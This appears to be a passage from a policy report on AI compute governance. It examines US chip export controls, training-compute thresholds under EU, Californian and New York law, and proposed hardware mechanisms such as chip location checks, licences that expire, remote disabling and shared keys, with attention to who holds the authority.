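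It is unclear whether Congress authorised all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. The department now says its October 2023 rules already prohibited the rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as a surprising claim. Congress delegated authority over exports in a 2018 law, but if an agency can reinterpret that authority while a bill to extend it is still pending, legislators have less control over its limits than the statute suggests.

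Congress has also tried to recover some control over individual sales. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, with 25% going to the United States government. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a complaint that the bill would handicap the president's dealings with China. Congress might have found the power hard to use, since a president can veto a joint resolution and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

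In early December 2026, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add measures to the annual defence bill that would ban sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and require a way to track chips sent abroad. The measures were not yet law. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a related measure from the defence bill, but Congress was less receptive in 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects the change to a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

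### Risks and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the dangers of compute governance. Computers are part of almost every area of life, so monitoring them could expose private activities and trade secrets. Permits and checks could slow an industry that grew quickly because most people could use a computer without permission. Central control could help governments suppress dissent or lead to regulatory capture. A mechanism for switching off chips remotely would also attract hackers.

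They propose five guardrails. American policy has mostly adopted the one that excludes small-scale computing. It has done less to protect privacy by technical means or to put safeguards into statute.

**Governments can leave out small-scale and non-AI computing.** Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a government can regulate them without touching phones or home computers. The 2023 order and the export controls both concentrate on large-scale AI computing. In the example above, the customer's bill would be about $134 million at the rental price Sastry and colleagues use, which excludes almost any individual or university. But the November rule applies to smaller operations. WilmerHale calls its limit notably low, less than half the size of an order that needed no licence under the AI Diffusion Rule. The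 department never enforced that Biden-era regulation and has now rescinded it. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the earlier exemption covered orders from universities and research organisations.

**Use technology that protects privacy.** In principle, a chip could send a regulator only a "yes" or "no" on whether a computation complied with the rules. The November rule relies on ordinary business records instead. These mainly concern companies and do not include the contents of a computation, which limits the intrusion. But the rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. An operator claiming this exemption must know what its customer is doing with the chips, which the customer's bill cannot show, so it may have to ask for information that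 this guardrail is meant to protect.

**Governments should control access in advance only where later penalties would not be enough.** Penalties fall short when a harm would be too large for anyone to compensate, as with a catastrophe or a serious threat to national security. The government justifies export controls on national security grounds, and its case is plausible for the chips that could train the most capable military systems. The H200 sales are harder to justify on those grounds, because paying the American government 25% does not make the chips any less dangerous for China to have. If the chips are safe enough to sell to China, the payment looks more like trade policy than risk control.

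Sastry and colleagues recommend **reviewing the controls at least once a year**, because a limit can become too loose or too strict as technology changes. The Commerce Department has changed its chip rules repeatedly since 2022. But it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and did not formally rescind it until November 2026. For a year and a half, companies had to work out which parts of the published rules still mattered. A review required by statute might have forced an earlier decision. The American programme for dangerous germs and toxins has such a review every two years.

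The controls should have legal limits and fair procedures, set in statute if possible. These could restrict what information a regulator may demand, require public comment on new rules, and protect whistleblowers. The department is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but companies had to start obeying it two months before that deadline. A whistleblower bill passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House. It would protect employees who report illegal exports from retaliation and give them between 10 and 30 per cent of any fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This would make violations by exporters easier to discover, but it would do less to expose any misuse of the controls by the department itself.

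### Making access to chips conditional on regulation

Haydn Belfield, who co-led the 2024 paper, has since proposed using access to chips as an incentive to accept regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that only developers who submit to government oversight should be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

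The obligations would increase in stages. At first, a company would notify the government before a large training run. Later, it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval before starting, as companies already do for rocket launches. Data centres would provide anonymised reports on chip use, and inspectors could visit to confirm them. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and a regulator could block its release.

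This could strengthen public authority in a way that fines often do not. A rich company might treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it cannot train a frontier model without chips. The regulator could also act before the model existed, when a mistake was still easy to correct. If a legislature wrote the conditions into law, companies would need its permission to train, and a later legislature could change the terms. Belfield expects the burden to fall on the 5 to 10 largest companies, for whom compliance would be a small part of the cost of training.

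Belfield would extend the same bargain to countries. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain suits this better than nuclear materials do, because many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

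But the same concentration would make a few governments gatekeepers for everyone else. In practice, a parliament could reject the agency's standards only if its country could manage without advanced chips. Poorer countries would be at a particular disadvantage because they often have less money and fewer trained officials to run the regulator that certification would require. Sastry and colleagues raise this problem for any scheme that reserves chips for countries with capable governments. Giving importing countries real votes in the agency would reduce the problem, but the governments that control the supply could still ignore decisions they disliked.

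The scheme might also weaken over time. Belfield assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous numbers of advanced chips, and accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, changed that. Countries that lost access would have a stronger reason to build their own supply chains, as China is trying to do. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which would give those countries time to do so.

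The November export rule already treats countries unequally on a smaller scale. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the American government considers them likely smuggling routes. No licence is needed when the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. A Brazilian firm building a data centre in São Paulo may therefore have to wait for a decision by officials in Washington, whom Brazilian voters cannot remove, while an American competitor in the same city can receive the same chips without a licence.

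## Who sets the thresholds, and who can change them?

Laws that regulate AI by training compute need a threshold to separate the training runs they cover from the rest. A developer above the threshold may have to notify officials, test its model and report accidents, while one just below it may have none of these duties, even if its model can do the same things. Anyone who can change the threshold can therefore impose these duties on a company, or lift them, without changing the rest of the law.

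### One model, two thresholds

Engineers often estimate the compute used to train a language model with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

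Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but about a third of the 10^26 that California and New York use. In the EU, the developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. The two states' laws on frontier models would not apply.

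If training becomes three times as efficient every year, an equally capable model will need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, still just above the European threshold. After two years it will need 4 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both thresholds, although it will be no less dangerous than the original. The threefold rate is an assumption, but a slower rate would only delay this result.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. As compute grows, a fixed threshold covers more models every year, many of them well behind the frontier, but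 it can still miss efficient models as capable as the ones that first worried legislators.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what counts as training. A developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training stays below the EU threshold if post-training adds 1%, which Heim and Koessler considered typical in 2024. If post-training adds 14%, about the highest share they knew of apart from a small robotics model, the total rises to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes post-training and the generation of synthetic training data in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. That was reasonable when post-training was small, but it would leave out more of the training now that developers rely on post-training for much of their progress.

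### Who can change each number

| Measure | Compute threshold | Who can change it | What happens if legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission's new number takes effect |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | The Commerce Secretary or the president | The executive's decision stands |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature, by amending the law | The old number stays |
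| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The state legislature, by amending the law | The old number stays |

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission, the EU's executive, can amend this threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the legislature. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The EU treaty also allows the legislature to withdraw the Commission's delegated powers. The unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP in September 2026.

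The Commission can also classify an individual model below the line as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer above the line can try to show that its model's capabilities do not justify the classification. The Commission could therefore designate the efficient model in the example at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. But the developer would then depend on an official judgment that is harder to predict than a published number, and voters would find it harder to check whether the Commission treated companies equally.

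The Commission's AI Office has outlined another threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Out-Law News reports that a company using more than a third of 10^25 FLOP for a modification would be responsible for the modified model as though it were the original provider. The office assumed that no existing modification was that large. The threshold could matter a great deal if post-training keeps growing, although it comes from officials' guidance and not from a vote in Parliament.

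**The 2023 executive order.** President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the executive even more power. It required the Commerce Secretary to define which models companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the secretary did so, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Congress did not vote on either number, or on President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025.

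California's SB 53 defines a frontier model in the statute itself. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definition. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify the answer, and it must take advice from academics, industry and the open-source community. The legislature then decides whether to act.

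The legislators who passed SB 53 foresaw the problem of efficient models. They acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The department can warn legislators if such risks emerge, but it cannot lower the threshold itself.

**New York.** The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, reached a similar result after substantial amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets the office require additional reports from developers already covered,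 but does not expressly let it change the 10^26 definition, so the office would apparently need the legislature to extend the law to more companies. From 2028, the office must send an annual report to the governor and to legislative leaders of both parties, including any changes to the law that it recommends.

### Accountability and speed

A threshold set in statute has clear democratic advantages. Legislators vote on it in public, companies can read it, and voters know whom to blame if it is wrong. But legislators have many other things to do, so they can be slow to update it. An agency can react sooner and employ specialists to follow the research. However, most people will never hear about its decision, and the companies most affected can afford to follow every step.

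The EU and California also differ in what happens when the legislature doesn't act, as the last column of the table shows. In the EU, a Commission proposal takes effect unless Parliament or the Council stops it, so a major change can pass because Parliament was too busy to object. In California, an outdated number stays in place until the legislature changes it. Both legislatures can still intervene, but these rules affect what happens when they aren't paying attention, which for a technical definition is probably most of the time.

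Agencies can be slow as well. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no deadline. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should move with the frontier because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If they are right, the threshold, still unchanged in September 2026, had probably fallen well behind the definition by then. California's department has less power than the Commission, but it must at least consider every year whether the threshold should change.

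Legislatures can also move quickly. New York passed the first version of RAISE in 2025 and amended it before it took effect. The amendment weakened the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how it narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. But the change went through the legislature, so citizens can find out who voted for it.

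Legislators could combine the two approaches. They might let an agency change a threshold after public comment, but make the new number expire after a year or two unless the legislature approved it. The agency could then respond quickly to a dangerous new model, and elected representatives would still have to take responsibility for a lasting change.

Training compute might matter legally even where no legislature has set a threshold. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators could use it as a proxy for risk under existing laws. For example, a judge deciding whether a developer had been careless might expect more testing of a model that took more compute to train. Compute would then be more widely used to measure danger without any public decision about whether it is a good measure.

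### Is training compute a good proxy for risk?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that existing thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere at the time, thinks policymakers rely too heavily on the idea that bigger models are more dangerous. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to teach a system to recognise cats in images. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Similarly, the language model Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion.

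Hooker attributes much of this progress to better data and better methods of training and use. She also thinks researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. If so, nobody can know whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold. Hooker found no policy that justified its choice. Larger models do tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but she notes that these problems already appear far below either threshold. She wants governments to say which future risks they are trying to catch, so that the public can judge whether those risks deserve scarce staff and money.

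Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes largely the same case to policymakers. It contrasts compute with birth weight, where doctors have good evidence linking low weight to harm. It also warns that developers might try to stay under a threshold instead of making their models safer. Cohere builds AI models and so had an interest in how governments regulated them, but its argument rests largely on published research that others can check.

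Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. A regulator should use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations should then determine which safeguards those models need. Compute suits the first step because a developer can estimate it before training begins. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but think Hooker misrepresents how the American and European rules use it. The rules support them on this point, since the EU lets developers contest a classification and the American order mainly required reports.

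Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Many of Hooker's examples are compatible with this. BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024, so comparing them shows how far methods improved in two years, not that small models lead at any given time. Hooker's evidence therefore weakens the case for keeping a threshold fixed for years more than the case for using compute as a filter.

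Updating the threshold is difficult, though, because there are reasons to move it in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a dangerous ability then takes less compute. But they also bring more start-ups and universities within reach of any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may learn that models they once feared are fairly harmless. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on how society weighs a missed danger against an unnecessary burden, and on how well it can defend itself. Dahl's point that experts have no special authority over such trade-offs also applies.

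To avoid repeated amendments, Hooker would set the threshold automatically at a percentile of the models released each year. She would also use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler mention tying the threshold to the model trained with the most compute, perhaps at a tenth of its total. Under that formula, a company that trained the largest model with 10^27 FLOP would raise the threshold to 10^26 and exempt every rival whose model fell below it, whether or not those models had become safer. Hooker's percentile would give one company less influence, but developers might not know whether the rule covered them until the year's models were out. Someone would still need the authority to override either formula.

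### What a training threshold misses

Developers can also make a model more capable after training ends by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. The computation a model performs in use, called inference, does not count toward the training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that enough inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it, though a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Adding inference to the legal total would be difficult, because the same model might be below the threshold for a customer who asks it short questions and above it for one who lets it work on a problem for a week.

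*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) identifies two further gaps. A model can gain abilities when someone connects it to tools, memory and outside data, and developers can compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once takes only 10^24 in one that relies heavily on inference, so the second model could fall a factor of ten below even the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that developers can also save training compute by reusing existing models or by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Heim and Koessler's argument that a company can evade a threshold only by building a weaker model is therefore less convincing than it was in 2024.

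Ansari writes that the European and American thresholds do not address inference. Inference does not trigger them, but some of the resulting duties do cover a model's use. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. The gap is that California encourages, but does not require, developers to report serious incidents caused by models below the threshold.

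Governments could regulate inference more directly. Ansari assesses 20 tools for doing so and finds that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. For instance, cloud companies count how much text a model generates while reasoning and record which account made each request. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgment, although a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. They cover whether the technology exists, not whether a regulator could rely on it. None of the 20 tools was adequate against a state that operated the model itself, and tools run by a cloud provider are much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

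A threshold on inference would also be more intrusive than one on training, because monitoring individual requests could reveal a user's health or politics, while monitoring a training run reveals information about a company's project. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine first. A legislature that wanted to add inference thresholds would have to decide how much of people's ordinary AI use the government or a cloud provider may monitor.

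### Spending, revenue and capability

Legislatures can use other triggers alongside compute, such as spending. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the first version of RAISE covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A spending threshold is easy to understand and excludes small projects. But as chips become cheaper, $100 million buys more compute, so a developer can train a larger model without reaching the limit. A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to cross it.

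The final version of RAISE uses revenue instead, as SB 53 does. Both laws place their heaviest duties on a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Accountants can verify this figure, and it roughly tracks a company's ability to pay for compliance, but it is a much weaker measure of danger. For example, a start-up with $2 billion from investors and hardly any customers might spend $300 million training a model above 10^26 operations. New York's original test would have made it a large developer. Under the final test, it has only the basic duties, such as publishing a short report on the model and reporting critical incidents. A company with higher revenue could have all the duties even if its model were less capable.

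Capability is closer to what legislators care about. A law could apply to any model that gives substantial help with a biological attack, however much compute or money went into it. But nobody can measure this reliably until training is at least partly complete, and the result depends on who designs the test and how hard they try to draw out the ability. Heim and Koessler therefore think capability tests work better as a second step. They also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. In the earlier example, the efficient model would still count as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. But the regulator would have to estimate the adjustment, and a developer near the threshold would have good reason to dispute it.

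California and New York already use capability thresholds, but they leave large developers to set them in their own safety frameworks. In New York, a developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty. Both states let a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

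## What would controls built into chips allow, and who would hold the keys?

A compute threshold works only if developers report their training runs honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check such reports. Some engineers propose building the check into the chips. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could show where a chip is, record how much work it does, or make it stop. A mechanism that can stop a chip usually needs a secret digital key, and whoever holds it can decide whether other people's computers keep running.

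### Location verification

Many AI chips can already prove their identity. The manufacturer gives each one a secret code at the factory, and the chip uses it to sign messages. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains how this can help locate a chip. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply.

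Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

200,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually shorter than the maximum the reply time allows, because cables bend and equipment takes time to respond. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a 10-millisecond reply rules out every city in China, since the nearest is about 1,900 km away, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Singapore. A 20-millisecond reply would allow a distance of 2,000 km, enough to reach the Chinese island of Hainan.

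A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server that contacted it, while a slow one could come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data centre with a poor connection. The method also assumes that nobody is impersonating the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

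The result of a location check goes to whoever runs the servers, which could be the manufacturer or a government. Officials could respond to a failed check by sending an inspector or refusing the exporter further sales, but the check itself does not stop anything. It would not have exposed INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that reportedly rented restricted chips in Indonesia, because the chips really were there.

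### Workload reporting

A chip can also record how much work it does. Nvidia's H100 already tracks operations, memory use, data traffic and power. But engineers added these counters to find faults, not to withstand an operator who wants to mislead a regulator.

Software can use similar signals to guess what a customer is doing. Ansari reports that such programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If a program also misjudged 5% of ordinary jobs, it would wrongly flag 500 of every 10,000. Researchers have not systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their training.

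A more secure design would do the counting in a protected part of the chip. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks with up to 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another proposal would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, where it would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.

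The chip could send the count to the data-centre operator, or directly to a regulator, who could compare it with developers' own reports. A chip with a built-in cap could also halt when the count reached a set total.

### Licences that expire unless renewed

Export licences are permits that officials grant to companies. A chip licence, by contrast, would be a short digital message that lets the chip do a certain amount of work. In one proposed design, renewal works like this:

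1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a new licence for that number with its private key.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has permanently written into its memory. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence.
4. Each computation uses up part of the chip's allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working until it receives another licence.

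Another version would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance, so a one-day job would take 100 days. Intel already sells some processors with features that customers can pay to unlock, which shows the basic idea is commercially practical.

The chip measures its remaining allowance, and the issuer learns at least that more has been requested. The issuer could also demand a location check or workload report before renewing. Because the chip stops when its allowance runs out unless the issuer renews it, the issuer could enforce almost any condition without first proving a violation. A legislature could give the private key to someone else, but it could not change the public key in chips already sold.

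### Remote disabling

The simplest way to disable a chip remotely is to withhold its next licence. If licences last a week, the chip stops working within a week. A licence could be withheld because of a failed location check, a sign of tampering or an official's decision. The key holder receives any alert and can disable the chip even if it is in another country.

Disabling a chip could affect people who have done nothing wrong, since many customers may rent time on the same chips. Some designs would destroy part of a chip if someone tried to open it. A court could order an issuer to renew a licence, but an appeal would come too late to save a chip destroyed by mistake.

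### How much of this exists?

Ansari reviewed research on compute governance from 2022 to 2026 and engineering work on hardware security. He combined overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms, of which seven are for monitoring, six for verifying claims and seven for enforcement. He rated how close each is to practical use on a four-point scale adapted from one engineers use. Where his sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because they come in several versions.

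| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | It needs engineering work but no basic research | Location checks by software, a registry of chips |
| Requires R&D | It is plausible but has no working prototype | Secure counting of operations, off-switches, proof of training |
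| Speculative | It is a concept with no clear route to a product | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs |

The mechanisms that can be deployed now need no new function in the chip, but those that would give a key holder the most power are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counting, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms started in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can regulate.

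The ratings are based on published accounts, not tests of the hardware. Remote disabling is rated "requires R&D" for engineering but only "speculative" for politics, because many countries would object to a foreign power being able to switch off their computers.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers to comply with American export rules. In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, accused the company of building kill switches and extensive tracking functions into its chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. The regulator attributed the claim to American AI experts. Members of Congress had already proposed mandatory location checks, which gave China reason to worry about future chips. But that proposal was not evidence about the H20.

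Nvidia denied the accusation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published the statement in English and Chinese and used it to urge American policymakers to abandon proposals for such features. Nvidia mainly argued that a hidden switch would give hackers a single point of failure to attack. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access made people trust it less.

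The comparison is a good argument against a kill switch with one key, since anyone who stole the key might stop a great many chips. It is a weaker argument against a public location check that cannot turn anything off. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to reassure Chinese buyers and avoid new American rules. Its denial may still be true, but a customer cannot easily check it by examining a chip with billions of transistors. Some engineers therefore want the designs of security processors to be public. Buyers would still need assurance that the factory had built the published design.

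### Control by the manufacturer

Nvidia has since developed its own location checks. In December 2025, it described its Fleet Intelligence software as an optional service for monitoring data centres. On 30 November 2026, shortly before its chief executive testified to Congress about export controls, the company said it would make the software mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips.

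A program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program, whose code is public, can read data from the chips but not control them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from communication delays, though Nvidia has not said exactly how it will establish locations during government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who refuse.

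A manufacturer can introduce a system like this faster than a legislature can, and change it as problems appear. But no elected body approved Nvidia's requirement. Nvidia receives the data, including how heavily customers use their chips, and decides what happens to those who don't comply. Customers could buy from someone else, though Nvidia's dominance makes that difficult. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried about delays for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

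### The Chip Security Act

The original version of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days, before companies could export them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder bill 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this bill did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Its supporters still said it required location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

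The House passed its annual defence bill without comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The Senate's version included the act by November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland's sources said the act had changed little when congressional leaders agreed to add it to the final package in December, but the leaders had not yet released the text or put it to a vote.

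*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered on 28 June, is the fullest version from 2026. It gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but it need not be part of the chip. Software that contacts a landmark server would qualify, as would regular inspections and, in some cases, a trusted American company's confirmation that it still has every chip.

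The Secretary could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Three congressional committees would receive:

- a report within 210 days on the mechanisms the department planned to require, with a timetable and any suggestions for loosening export controls on chips that have them
- a report within two years, and then annually for three more, on possible improvements
- at least 30 days' notice before the Secretary waived any requirement, with a detailed quantitative analysis of the reasons

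The reports would be unclassified, though they could have classified annexes, and would help legislators judge the technology. But the amendment does not require the department to tell Congress how many chips have disappeared or how many honest users have failed a check. The Secretary also has only to notify the committees of a waiver, so Congress would need to pass another law to stop one.

The amendment's protection against kill switches is also limited. It states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require one, but it does not forbid the Secretary from doing so. The amendment also excludes chips in the United States, so the checks would mostly affect foreign operators and their customers, who cannot vote in American elections and for whom the amendment creates no separate appeals process.

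### Sharing the keys

If several governments held keys, none could control the system alone. Ansari describes proposals under which a large training run could start only after all the required parties had signed it electronically. Other proposals would require a majority of a defined group of governments to approve a chip's licence.

The effect of sharing the keys depends on whether the parties must agree to keep chips running or to stop them. Suppose five governments share the keys and all five must approve each renewal of the chips' permission to run. Any one of them could then stop the chips by refusing. If three approvals were enough, stopping the chips would take three refusals. But if the chips ran by default and all five had to agree to disable them, any one government could prevent a shutdown.

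The second arrangement would protect a country from a hostile neighbour, but a government could also use its veto to protect one of its own companies that had broken the rules. Nobody has built a joint system for approving training runs. Designers would have to decide how to choose the parties, where to store the keys, and what would happen if one party did not answer. Parliaments might have no say under joint control, because each government's executive branch might hold its key. A legislature could require its own approval, but this would slow routine renewals.

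### Proving a fact without exposing the work

Privacy-preserving verification would let a developer prove one fact about a training run, such as that it used fewer than 10^26 operations, while keeping the model and its training data secret. One method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a chip can run a program out of reach of the computer's owner. The program would check the total number of operations and sign a statement that it was below the limit. The regulator could verify the signature without seeing the calculation. The same method could show that a model had achieved a certain safety test result, or that its developer had not used a prohibited dataset.

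Nvidia's H100 has such an environment, but the versions Ansari reviewed in April 2026 did not support work across many chips, and a frontier training run needs thousands. In another approach, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and record a digital fingerprint of each. An inspector could later choose a section of the training, rerun it on a computer both sides trust, and check that the results match. Researchers have not yet developed a version of this approach that is both secure and efficient enough.

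Chip records could also help show that a secret training run did not happen. Suppose a data centre can perform 10^27 operations a year, and verified records show that 9.5 × 10^26 of them went to ordinary use of existing models. The remaining 5 × 10^25 operations would be too few for a 10^26 training run at that site. To rule out a run spread across several sites, inspectors would need similar records from all of them.

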